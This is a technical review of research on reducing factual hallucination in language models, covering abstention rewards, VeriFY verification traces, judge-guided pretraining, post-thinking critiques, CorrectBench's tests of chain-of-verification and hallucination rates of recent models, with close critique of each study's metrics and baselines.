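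Without documents, almost all of the benefit comes from abstention. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%, as its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. With documents, Llama's correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. A reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else raised correct answers further, to 52.2%, but left 47.7% wrong because the model almost stopped abstaining.

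The gains held with three different judge models. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose slightly from 83.0% to 84.6%, so the training didn't damage simple reasoning. The study doesn't test long answers, where a model needs to leave out individual claims instead of refusing the whole request.

A score that ignores abstentions can make this kind of training look better than it is. Amatya and colleagues tested the released version of KnowRL, another reinforcement learning method, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, which reproduces the published gain. But the trained model declined to answer 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

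### Checking each step of the reasoning

FAIR's reward does not count errors in the chain of thought. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (later retitled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), also score each sentence of the reasoning, giving +1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. If an answer is right but one of its reasoning sentences is false, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest more likely. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematics performance with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

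The gains look weaker in *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used this method as a baseline on 3B models. With Qwen2.5 3B, it averaged 20.0 across four hallucination tests, better than the untrained model's 17.9 but worse than the 23.2 from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. Wang and colleagues also found that checking every claim in the reasoning lowered accuracy on LongFact, perhaps because the checker treated tentative thoughts as final claims.

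FARCA addresses the checker's mistakes by applying each verdict only to the words that express the claim and giving less weight to verdicts that don't depend on the evidence. To measure this dependence, it removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the check again. If the score hardly changes, the checker was probably relying on something else. The same test might help with the true claims that VeriScore marks as unsupported. Removing an irrelevant sentence would rarely change such a verdict, so FARCA would give it less weight.

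FARCA averaged 25.4 on the four tests, about two points above ordinary reinforcement learning. Setting every weight to 1 lowered that average by roughly one point. Xie and colleagues report a much larger lead in mathematics (63.2 against 53.2 on the MATH-500 test). This is odd because both models had ordinary training on the mathematics problems. The runs may have differed in more than the factual reward.

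The most useful result for FAIR's argument comes from a baseline in which the researchers trained the same Qwen and Llama models on mathematics alone. Both models' scores fell on all four hallucination tests, with Qwen dropping from 30.4 to 18.1 on TruthfulQA. FAIR suspected this effect but had no like-for-like comparison. This comparison uses the same starting model, which makes the case considerably stronger, at least for small models.

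### Why the methods can't be ranked

Biographies are the nearest thing to a common test for the long-form methods.

| Training | Starting model | Precision on biographies | Right claims per biography | Helpfulness or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore reward | Qwen3 8B | 23.8 → 48.3 | – | AlpacaEval 54.7 → 42.2 |
| No contradictions | Qwen3 8B | 23.8 → 54.2 | 8.8 → 8.6 | AlpacaEval 54.7 → 53.9 |
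| No contradictions | Qwen3 4B | 18.1 → 53.5 | – | AlpacaEval 41.7 → 43.0 |
| Every claim supported | Qwen3 4B | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 | AIME 2025 50.0 → 47.5 |
| Baidu's full reward | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 61.1 → 65.0 | – | LongFact win rate 97.6 |

Precision rises in every row, but the sizes of the gains aren't comparable because the studies used different prompts, evidence and checking models. These differences alone can shift the result by ten points. Before training, Qwen3 4B scored 18.1% in one study and 28.7% in another, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.9% in FAIR's tests and 35.8% in the rerun.

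The last column is even harder to compare, because a win rate against one's own starting model, a general chat test and a mathematics competition measure different things. None of them shows whether a biography left out something the reader needed. TruthRL and FARCA don't fit in the table because they mostly tested short answers. Several of these teams ran rival methods on the same tests with the same starting model, but each was also promoting its own method. Amatya and colleagues had no method to promote, though they used smaller training budgets than the original papers.

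## Can a model learn to check itself during training?

A model can learn to check its own answers, but the evidence comes from questions with a single right answer, such as quiz questions and mathematics problems. Two projects from 2026 moved the check from the prompt into training, and neither tested a self-checking model on long-form answers.

### VeriFY: worked examples of checking

Most factuality training rewards accurate answers and leaves the model to find its own way of producing them. VeriFY, which researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute released in February 2026, instead shows the model how to check. It uses supervised fine-tuning on "verification traces", texts that go through five stages:

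1. The model drafts a short answer.
2. It writes a verification question about the same fact.
3. It answers the verification question.
4. It answers the original question again in the light of that result.
5. It compares its two answers to the original question. If they agree, it gives the answer. If not, it says that it doesn't know.

In one trace, the question is "Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published?" and the draft answer is Eisenhower. A reworded version of the question produces Truman, so the trace ends in a refusal. Truman is correct, and chain-of-verification (CoVe) would probably have given it as the final answer. VeriFY is more cautious because a conflict shows only that at least one answer is wrong, not which one.

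The model being trained writes all the answers in its training traces, while the larger Gemma 3 27B writes the verification questions and judges whether the answers agree. For these traces, the model being trained answers each verification question in a prompt that omits the draft, as in factored verification. But after training, it writes the whole trace in one go with the draft in view, as in CoVe's joint variant. The checks in the training examples are therefore more independent of the draft than those the trained model can carry out.

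### Leaving false answers out of the loss

A trace that demonstrates how to catch an error has to contain the error. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to write "Eisenhower" along with everything else. VeriFY avoids this by masking the loss:

loss = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the word fragment at position t, and p is the probability the model gives it based on the preceding text. In ordinary fine-tuning, mₜ is always 1. VeriFY sets mₜ to 0 throughout any answer stage that contains a hallucination. The false sentence stays in the text, so the model learns what to do after such a draft but isn't trained to write one.

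The researchers compared two masking schemes, minimal masking and span masking, with training on the full trace. They trained eight chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on quiz questions from TriviaQA. Other comparison methods included knowledge probing, which replaces a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and trains it on the result, and self-consistency, which needs no training. In self-consistency, the model answers several times and declines if fewer than half of the extra answers agree with the first.

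The table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions that two of the models got right, got wrong or declined.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: right | Wrong | Declined | Gemma 3 12B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 42.8 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 23.1 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge probing | 41.1 | 8.1 | 50.8 | 62.4 | 6.4 | 31.3 |
| Self-consistency | 52.7 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
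| VeriFY, no masking | 44.1 | 6.7 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 52.5 | 14.1 | 33.3 | 72.0 | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 51.7 | 10.4 | 37.9 | 70.9 | 7.2 | 21.9 |

With span masking, wrong answers fell by 34% to 76% across the eight models, while right answers fell by only 2% to 9%. The published headline figure is lower, a 9.7% to 53.3% reduction in hallucination. Span masking was far more selective than CoVe was on its first list questions, where CoVe also removed more than a third of the right names.

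In VeriFY, precision is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, and recall is the number of right answers divided by the total of right answers and unnecessary refusals. For Gemma 3 12B, span masking and knowledge probing had almost the same precision (90.8% and 90.7%), but recall was 90.2% with span masking and 81.2% with knowledge probing. So besides making the model cautious, the checking helped it choose which questions to decline.

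F1 is less useful here because wrong answers don't reduce this kind of recall. A model that never declines to answer has a recall of 100%. Gemma 2 9B would get an F1 of 87.5 by answering everything, higher than its 86.0 after knowledge probing and not far below the 91.1 it reached with VeriFY.

The case for masking is weaker than the case for the traces. The researchers suspect that training on the full trace reinforces hallucinated content, yet five of the eight models gave fewer wrong final answers without masking than with either masking scheme. Masking mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. Both results would make sense if unmasked training makes the drafts worse, because a bad draft conflicts with the check more often and the model then declines to answer.

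### How far the habit carries over

The researchers trained the models only on TriviaQA but also tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles; Natural Questions, which came from Google searches; and FreshQA, whose answers can change over time. With minimal masking, Gemma 2 9B's precision rose from 44.2% to 56.0% on HotpotQA, from 53.5% to 64.3% on Natural Questions and from 50.0% to 58.2% on FreshQA. However, 44% of the answers it gave on HotpotQA were still wrong.

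Llama 3.1 8B, the model FAIR used for its reasoning experiments, benefited much less. Its precision on HotpotQA was 49.9% before training, 50.2% with minimal masking and 49.2% with span masking. Before training, it already declined to answer about a third of these questions, which may have left fewer easy errors to remove.

General knowledge suffered little. Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU changed by less than two points for every model.

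How well traces work also depends on which model wrote them. When Gemma 2 9B was trained on traces from Qwen 2.5 7B, it declined only 1.5% of questions. The researchers suggest that each family of models represents uncertainty differently. But results also varied within the Gemma family. The 9B model declined 17% of questions after training on the 2B model's traces, while the 2B model declined only 4% after training on the 9B model's traces. A simpler explanation is that a stronger model's traces show confident, consistent answers to questions the weaker model can't answer. FLAME trained a model on text the model itself had generated for the same reason.

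The institute has since used self-verification traces in its own Arabic and English system. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma 3, in which the traces replace the knowledge probing used for the previous generation. The paper's main comparison of the two generations doesn't show how much the traces helped, because it covers language and general knowledge, and the new model is also three times as large.

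### Could a prompt have done the same?

VeriFY concludes that models have to learn to reason about uncertainty in training, but its experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. The experiment tested models without this training by inserting an unrelated question and answer before the real question, to see whether the disturbance would expose uncertain answers. In a second version, the prompt also contained the model's draft answer.

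| Setup | Gemma 2 2B, F1 | Gemma 2 9B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering every question (calculated) | 74.1 | 87.5 |
| Unrelated question inserted | 70.6 | 83.8 |
| Draft and unrelated question inserted | 74.5 | 87.4 |
| VeriFY | 81.7 | 91.2 |

These prompts did no better than having the model answer every question, but they contained no instruction to check anything. A fairer test would have been to prompt a model without VeriFY training to go through VeriFY's five stages, or to use CoVe, which was not among the baselines. Self-consistency, the closest competitor that needs no training, did much better than the disturbed prompts. With Gemma 3 4B, VeriFY still gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as self-consistency and almost as many right ones.

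The researchers also tried nine kinds of verification question, one at a time. If the draft says Toronto is Canada's capital, the model might ask why Toronto is the capital, which country Toronto is the capital of, or where Canada's national government sits. The last of these rewords the original question, and it is the only one of the nine published examples that doesn't mention Toronto. Rewording gave the best F1 for both models tested, 81.2 for Gemma 2 2B and 91.2 for the 9B version. Its lead over the next best type was less than a point, but the result agrees with CoVe's earlier finding that a verification question should not repeat the draft's claim.

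It is harder to tell whether each type favours precision or recall, because the precision and recall columns seem to be swapped in that comparison. With rewording, it lists Gemma 2 2B at about 90% precision and about 74% recall, almost the reverse of the main results. A swap would not affect F1.

### A stronger judge during pretraining

In FAIR's project, another model does the checking. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, which appeared in January 2026 and was last revised in November, argues that developers usually add factuality too late, after pretraining has shaped the model. Four of its 14 authors also worked on CoVe: Shehzaad Dhuliawala, Jing Xu, Xian Li and Jason Weston.

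Instead of predicting one word fragment at a time, the model writes whole passages and learns from judgments of them:

1. A program cuts a web text into an opening and the 128 word fragments that follow.
2. The model reads the opening and writes 16 continuations of its own.
3. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compares each one with the original continuation. It gives 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one.
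4. The same judge compares the continuations with one another for general quality, and the method adds this score to the first.
5. The scores determine which continuations form a pair for DPO.

The judge relies on the original text and its own knowledge, whereas the VeriScore reward in FAIR's reasoning work uses web search. It doesn't penalize unusual but plausible events, and a continuation with minor invented details usually scores 0.5. A bland continuation with nothing false scores the full 1, so only the quality score rewards the model for being informative.

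With 256 openings per step and 2,000 steps, the judge has to assess about eight million continuations, some 500 times as many as one pass through the questions in FAIR's reasoning work would require. The researchers acknowledge that this is slower than ordinary pretraining, but they expect extra computing power to become easier to find than extra text.

The researchers tested the factuality version by continuing to pretrain a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model. For comparison, they continued pretraining a control model on the same dataset with ordinary next-word prediction.

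| Test | Starting model | Ordinary training | Judge-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of web text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore questions, comparison | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval dialogue, comparison | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval questions, comparison | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval summaries, comparison | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
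| TruthfulQA, several correct options | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The reward for factuality was necessary. Training for quality alone gave an average of 43.6, and training for safety lowered it to 38.0. Using more continuations per opening also helped. The average rose from 46.2 with two continuations to 57.6 with 16, though eight were enough for most of that gain.

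### What the 15-point gain measures

The average mixes different kinds of score. In this experiment, "FActScore" is how often the judge found an answer more faithful to Wikipedia than a competing answer, not the share of supported claims. The HaluEval tests use the same kind of comparison, so the starting model scores about 50 on all four measures, whatever its accuracy.

GPT-OSS-120B judged the model's outputs in both training and evaluation, so the model could have learned what this judge tends to accept. Apart from the HaluEval summaries, the largest gain was on continuing web text, the task the model had practised. The comparison prompts also instruct the judge not to penalise an answer for being generic or leaving out details. Without a count of supported claims, the results don't show how much the model gained by saying less.

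Llama 3.1 8B's results cast particular doubt on the comparisons. It scored 66.4 on MMLU, against 26.4 for the 1.4B starting model, so it clearly knows more. Yet it scored only 8.3 on the HaluEval questions and 11.7 on the dialogues. HaluEval scores must therefore depend on something besides factual accuracy, perhaps the way an untuned model keeps generating text after answering.

The judge is only moderately reliable. In a trial on 200 passages, the researchers found through manual annotation that GPT-4o tended to judge best. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 73% of labels when both could see the original continuation. The share of continuations that GPT-OSS-120B called definite hallucinations also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 43% with the most lenient prompt to 93% with the strictest. The method also treats the original web text as correct, although it can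 contain errors.

TruthfulQA is the best evidence because its multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge. Scores rose by 5.3 and 6.6 points from a low starting level, which suggests that the training improved factual judgment, but by much less than the 15-point rise in the average.

### Judging an answer after writing it

The third part of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* has the model do the checking again. In "post-thinking", the model reasons, gives its answer and then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict. It learns to solve problems and judge its answers at the same time, but the critique has its own training signal, which takes one of three forms.

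- **Imitation.** GPT-OSS-120B or a smaller trained judge writes a critique, and the model learns to reproduce it.
- **A reward for the right verdict.** The model gets 1 if its verdict matches the known correctness of the answer, 0 if it doesn't, and −0.1 if it gives no proper verdict.
- **A reward for well-judged confidence.** The model states a probability c that its answer is correct and receives 1 − (c − r)², where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

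The last reward is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 earns an average of 0.79, while reporting 1.0 earns 0.70.

A model can also learn to approve almost everything, because most of its answers become acceptable as training proceeds. This happened in the safety experiments, where the self-judge labelled fewer than 10% of texts unsafe when half of them were. The researchers fixed this by training the critique only when they had one good and one bad answer to the same prompt. Its verdicts were then right about 86% of the time.

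For reasoning, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, where a program can compare each answer with the correct one. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 4.7 points higher than that of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The critique comes after the answer, so it can't have improved that answer directly. The researchers think learning to judge answers made the model better at solving problems. They may be right, but the model also went through more stages of training than the comparison model, which could explain the gain.

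When the model wrote eight solutions and weighted the vote by its verdicts on them, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.6 points higher than with a plain majority vote. When judging its own solutions, the model caught 80.6% of the wrong ones on the hard problems of OlympiadBench, but only 45.3% on the easier school problems of GSM8K.

Its mistakes resemble CoVe's. The critique worked best when it tested an answer by a different method, such as substituting a proposed solution into the original equation. When it repeated the derivation, it could repeat the error. On science questions from GPQA-Diamond, its verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about the same as guessing.

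The confidence experiment, with Qwen3 4B, gave better results outside mathematics. The table averages four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond. The second row counts only answers that the model gave a confidence of at least 0.5. The third row shows the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one; random guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Starting model | Reward for correct answers only | Confidence reward added |
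|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 65.0 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Accuracy, confident answers | 67.6 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Ranking of right above wrong | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the model's math but made it worse at judging its own answers. Adding the confidence reward reversed that decline, and the model still kept about 93% of its answers. The ranking score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0.60 to 0.76, so some of what this version learned carried over to science.

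It also helped with questions that have no answer, although the model had seen none in this training. When asked how many more trees died than survived in a typhoon, without being told how many there had been, the model assumed none survived and answered 9. In its critique, the model then identified this assumption as unsupported and gave the answer a 10% chance of being right.

That is the closest the post-thinking experiments come to testing for hallucination. They cover safety, reasoning, confidence and unanswerable questions, but not factual accuracy. The factuality tests in the first part of the paper did not use post-thinking.

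### Who checks, and what it costs

| Method | Who does the checking | When | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe, factored | The model, in separate prompts | At every answer | 13 model calls for ten questions |
| VeriFY | The model, in one continuous text | At every answer, after training on traces | One longer call |
| Judge-guided pretraining | GPT-OSS-120B | During training only | No extra cost |
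| Post-thinking | The model, after its answer | At every answer, after training | A short critique |

VeriFY uses a single call, but the model has to generate extra text. In the Peanuts trace, it takes about 200 words to reach a one-sentence refusal, which is a lot for a short question. Post-thinking adds proportionally less because the solutions are long. On the MATH-500 test, the median critique had 84 word fragments and the median solution had 815, so a critique added about 10%. But the voting results required eight solutions with eight critiques each, or nearly 15 times as much text as one solution.

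CoVe corrects errors within an answer. When a check fails, a model trained with VeriFY instead declines to answer, and one trained with post-thinking lowers its confidence or picks another solution. These responses suit a question with one answer, but a biography with three false dates needs three corrections. Training such a check would also require a label for every claim. Researchers can take these labels from an answer key for quiz questions and mathematics, but for a biography they would have to use a fallible checker such as VeriScore.

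## Do the gains persist in newer models?

There is little evidence that the gains persist in newer models. FAIR got its factuality gains with models from families that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. When other researchers have tried prompted self-checking on newer models, the gains that hold up have mostly been a few points, and they have been on short answers, mathematics or pictures rather than long factual text.

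| FAIR's method | Starting model | Family released | State before the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | Llama 65B | 2023 | Pretrained only |
| FLAME | Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Pretrained only |
| Reasoning for factuality | Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Trained to follow instructions |
| Judge-guided pretraining | Llama 2, 1.4 billion parameters | 2023 | Pretrained only |

Each method starts from a different model, so the results can't show how a method's gain changes as models improve. All four starting models are Llamas, and none could reason before answering. The only one that already worked as a chatbot had just 8 billion parameters. FAIR measured two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but trained neither.

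Work outside Meta provides some evidence that the gains from factuality training persist. Training with a VeriScore reward raised the precision of Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model from 2025, by about as much as FAIR's reward had raised Llama's. FAIR's retest of CoVe on Llama 3.1 found no clear gain on factual writing, and the tests on newer models described below use other tasks.

FAIR's trained models are research versions, not products. Gekhman and colleagues' report suggests that Meta applied FLAME's general principle in Llama 3's instruction training, but it doesn't show that Meta used FLAME's preference pairs or FAIR's later factuality reward in a released model.

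### CoVe on nine newer models

The broadest test of prompted checking is CorrectBench, the benchmark from the October 2025 paper *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* The researchers ran CoVe on nine models, using about 100 questions from each of seven existing tests. The table shows averages across the nine models.

| Test | Subject | Without CoVe | With CoVe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Facts from several articles | 80.76 | 83.04 | +2.28 |
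| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 79.96 | 78.54 | −1.42 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 18.56 | 37.41 | +18.85 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 86.46 | 92.23 | +5.77 |
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 61.23 | 71.12 | +9.89 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 75.12 | 79.30 | +4.18 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 72.71 | 76.96 | +4.25 |

None of these tasks requires a long factual answer. HotpotQA is the closest to CoVe's original purpose because its questions have short factual answers. The average gain on HotpotQA depends heavily on one model, QwQ-32B, which gained 13.7 points, while the other eight models gained 0.9 on average.

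The next table gives the starting score of four of the stronger models, with the change from CoVe in brackets.

| Model | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 (+0.9) | 80.7 (+8.2) | 22.5 (+22.6) | 69.5 (+16.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 (+0.2) | 80.3 (+10.3) | 32.3 (+10.9) | 83.5 (+1.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.3 (−0.6) | 83.4 (0.0) | 31.4 (+20.8) | 85.0 (−12.3) |
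| QwQ-32B | 62.4 (+13.7) | 82.8 (−9.8) | 10.9 (+13.8) | 73.8 (−7.7) |

The average loss on CommonsenseQA was small because gains in some models offset losses in others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude each gained 8 to 12 points, while all four open Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models scored lower. The two small ones lost the most, with drops of 10.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.4 for Qwen2.5 7B. Small models also had the largest losses when FAIR retested CoVe on long answers.

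CorrectBench offers little evidence on reasoning models. It counts DeepSeek-V3 as one, although Chen and colleagues used the same model as the non-reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, it reports only unaided scores. That leaves QwQ-32B, whose unaided scores are implausibly low. It got 63% on school mathematics and 20% on programming, the two subjects that reasoning-model training has focused on. With CoVe it got 94% and 57%. The scoring probably failed to recognise many of its first answers, in which case CoVe's final step may have helped mainly by restating them in the required form.

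It is also unclear which variant of CoVe the researchers used. Their cost analysis lists one model call per problem, but the published prompts describe four steps. In one published example, two friends split the cost of a 6-euro cake, and the verification question is "Is the cost of the cake confirmed to be 6 euros?" The model replied that it couldn't confirm this without more context. Asking verification questions in a separate prompt suits facts about the world, such as where a politician was born, but is little use for facts given only in the original problem.

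### Why accurate models gain less

CorrectBench also measured how often CoVe corrected or spoiled an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Let a be the model's accuracy before checking, c the share of wrong answers that the check corrects, and m the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − ma

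Claude started at 88.3%, so out of 100 answers CoVe would fix about 6.1 of the 12 wrong ones and spoil about 5.9 of the 88 right ones. The net gain is 0.2 points, which matches the reported result. (For GPQA, the same calculation gives a gain of 19 points instead of the reported 11, so the two analyses may have used different questions.)

The change is zero when a = c / (c + m), or 88.6% with these rates. Above that level, the same checking would do more harm than good. Llama 65B's list drafts were far below it. But the break-even point isn't fixed, because a better model may also be a better checker.

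### Did GPQA scores really rise by 19 points?

CorrectBench's most striking result is on GPQA, but the models' scores without CoVe make it doubtful. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give 25%. Without CoVe, the nine models averaged 18.56%, and six scored below 25%. Qwen2.5 7B got 7.5%, a score that guessing would almost never produce on 100 questions. GPT-4o also scored below the much older GPT-3.5. Ignorance can't explain scores below chance, so the models were probably giving answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

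The wording of the published prompts is a possible reason. The prompts listed for the baseline include a request for "a single numerical number" as the final answer, which doesn't suit questions whose answer is one of four lettered options. The prompts for chain-of-thought and a critique method called RCI contain the same phrase, and those methods averaged only 16.5% and 20.0% on GPQA. CoVe's final prompt asks for the answer in a marked box but doesn't say it must be a number.

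That can't be the whole explanation, because CommonsenseQA is also multiple-choice and its baseline was a normal 80%. The researchers also had people or GPT-4o judge ambiguous answers, so some of those should still have been marked correct. The models may instead have seen the GPQA questions without the options. In that case, 25% would not be the floor, and more of the gain could be real.

A better check is to compare CorrectBench with *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, a paper by researchers at Meta and Columbia University dated 2 December 2026. The paper also reports CoVe results on GPQA, using 100 questions and some of the same models as CorrectBench.

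| Model | CorrectBench, alone → with CoVe | Meta and Columbia, alone → with CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 family, 8B | 9.7 → 15.4 | 18 → 28 |
| Llama 3 family, 70B | 15.6 → 39.1 | 53 → 54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.5 → 36.2 | 28 → 32 |

The 70B Llama gained 23 points in CorrectBench and one point in the Meta and Columbia study. Even with CoVe, its CorrectBench score was 14 points below its unaided score in the other study. The prompts and sampled questions differed, but those differences should not triple a model's score. Across all eight models in the Meta and Columbia study, the average gain on GPQA was just under 4 points, and one of the two largest gains came from a model that had started well below chance. Most of CorrectBench's 19-point gain therefore probably came from an artificially low baseline.

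The strongest models have little room left to repeat such a gain. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of these questions, from its overall index because models already scored about as high as the test allows.

### Mathematics, science and common sense

The Meta and Columbia researchers used CoVe as a baseline for their own method, in which a model finds the first faulty step in its solution and resumes from just before it. They gave eight models 540 problems, mostly mathematics, with some science and common-sense questions. CoVe could repeat its cycle of checking and rewriting up to ten times.

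The table gives the change in the percentage of problems solved, calculated from the published scores. Self-Refine is a simpler method in which the model criticises its whole solution and then writes a new one.

| Model | Change with CoVe | Change with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +6.5 | +3.0 |
| Llama 8B | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama 70B | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.6 | +1.7 |
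| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.2 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.7 | +19.8 |

Changes of two or three points could easily be noise with this many problems. The smallest Llama gained 6.5 points, but more than half of that comes from CommonsenseQA, where its score rose from 48% to 67%. In another of the paper's experiments, the same model scored 59% on that test without any checking, so the 48% may have been low by chance, inflating the gain.

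The GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, are the newest in the study. They normally reason before they answer, but the researchers left that stage empty so that all the reasoning would be visible. Self-Refine then produced large gains, raising GPT-OSS-120B from 28% to 78% on AIME problems, while CoVe raised it only to 33%. The difference is probably due to how much the model could rework the problem under each method. With Self-Refine, it critiqued the full solution. With CoVe, it answered two to four narrow questions, each without seeing the original problem.

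CoVe's way of checking did better as part of the researchers' own method. In that method, the model answered each question while seeing the problem but not its own solution, and used the answers only to judge whether the solution was right. The models caught 59% of wrong solutions this way, up from 55% with a direct check of the full solution, and still accepted 89% of the right ones. But the CoVe-style check reliably increased the number of problems the whole method solved for only two of the eight models, and reliably reduced it for one.

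The larger GPT-OSS model was also a much better checker than most. With CoVe-style questions, it caught 85% of its wrong solutions and rejected only 4% of its right ones, while the 70B Llama caught 43% and rejected 7%. This suggests that, at least in mathematics and science, checking can help newer models at higher levels of accuracy than Claude's HotpotQA results imply.

### Questions about pictures

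In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model answered a question, wrote and answered one to three verification questions, then gave a yes/no verdict on its first answer. If the verdict was "no", it tried again. The researchers compared this with five prompts that asked directly whether the answer was right. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

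| Check | Photographs (VQA) | Science (ScienceQA) | Tables (TableVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 79.8 | 52.8 |
| One verification question | 51.7 | 81.4 | 53.7 |
| Two | 50.6 | 80.9 | 52.1 |
| Three | 50.2 | 80.6 | 51.4 |
| Best direct prompt for each test | 52.4 | 82.2 | 57.0 |

One verification question helped on all three tests, but every additional question lowered accuracy slightly. On tables, two questions were worse than none. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions reflect the model's own uncertainty or distract it from what the user asked. Each extra answer also adds a chance of a false alarm, because all the questions here are used to reach a single verdict. That problem should be smaller in a biography, where each question tests a different claim.

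In a larger comparison on five tests, Zhu and colleagues found that CoVe raised average accuracy by 2.4, 2.9 and 2.5 points for three small models. Directly asking the model to verify its answer did just as well. Their own method gained 8 to 9 points. It trains the model to judge its answer from five angles and to think again when its average confidence is below 50%.

Those gains need some caution because the paper's figures aren't entirely consistent. One analysis gives scores for models after ordinary reinforcement learning, without the training in verification. All 15 match, to two decimal places, the main results' scores for the untrained models. Training would have changed at least a few of them, so one set of labels must be wrong. It is therefore unclear which baseline was used for the 8-point gain or for CoVe's smaller one.

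### How often current models guess

The leading models of late 2026 still state false facts, and some do so far more readily than others. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which lets a model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

In late September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the rate at 15% for Google's model and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the published accuracy scores, these rates give the approximate results per 100 questions:

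| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

The Google model made fewer than half as many errors but also gave 13 fewer correct answers. The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the two models almost tied, at 42 and 43.

The gap soon widened. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the firm's test was 4%, while in November the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, set to reason for as long as possible, was 59%. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. A model can therefore be among the most knowledgeable and still guess more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer.

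Some of the change in scores over time may come from changes to the test. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version without the questions that had become too easy, and most models' overall scores fell. Removing easy questions should affect accuracy much more than the hallucination rate, which counts only the questions a model misses. The new version therefore probably doesn't explain why Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, but an update to the model or a change of settings could.

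### Why no single method can take the credit

These figures compare different companies' products, which differ in size, training data and settings as well as in any factuality training. To credit a method with a gain, we would need to compare two versions of one model that differ only in that method, but developers change many things at once. In *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, OpenAI attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

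A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly, as long as it declines nearly all the others. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

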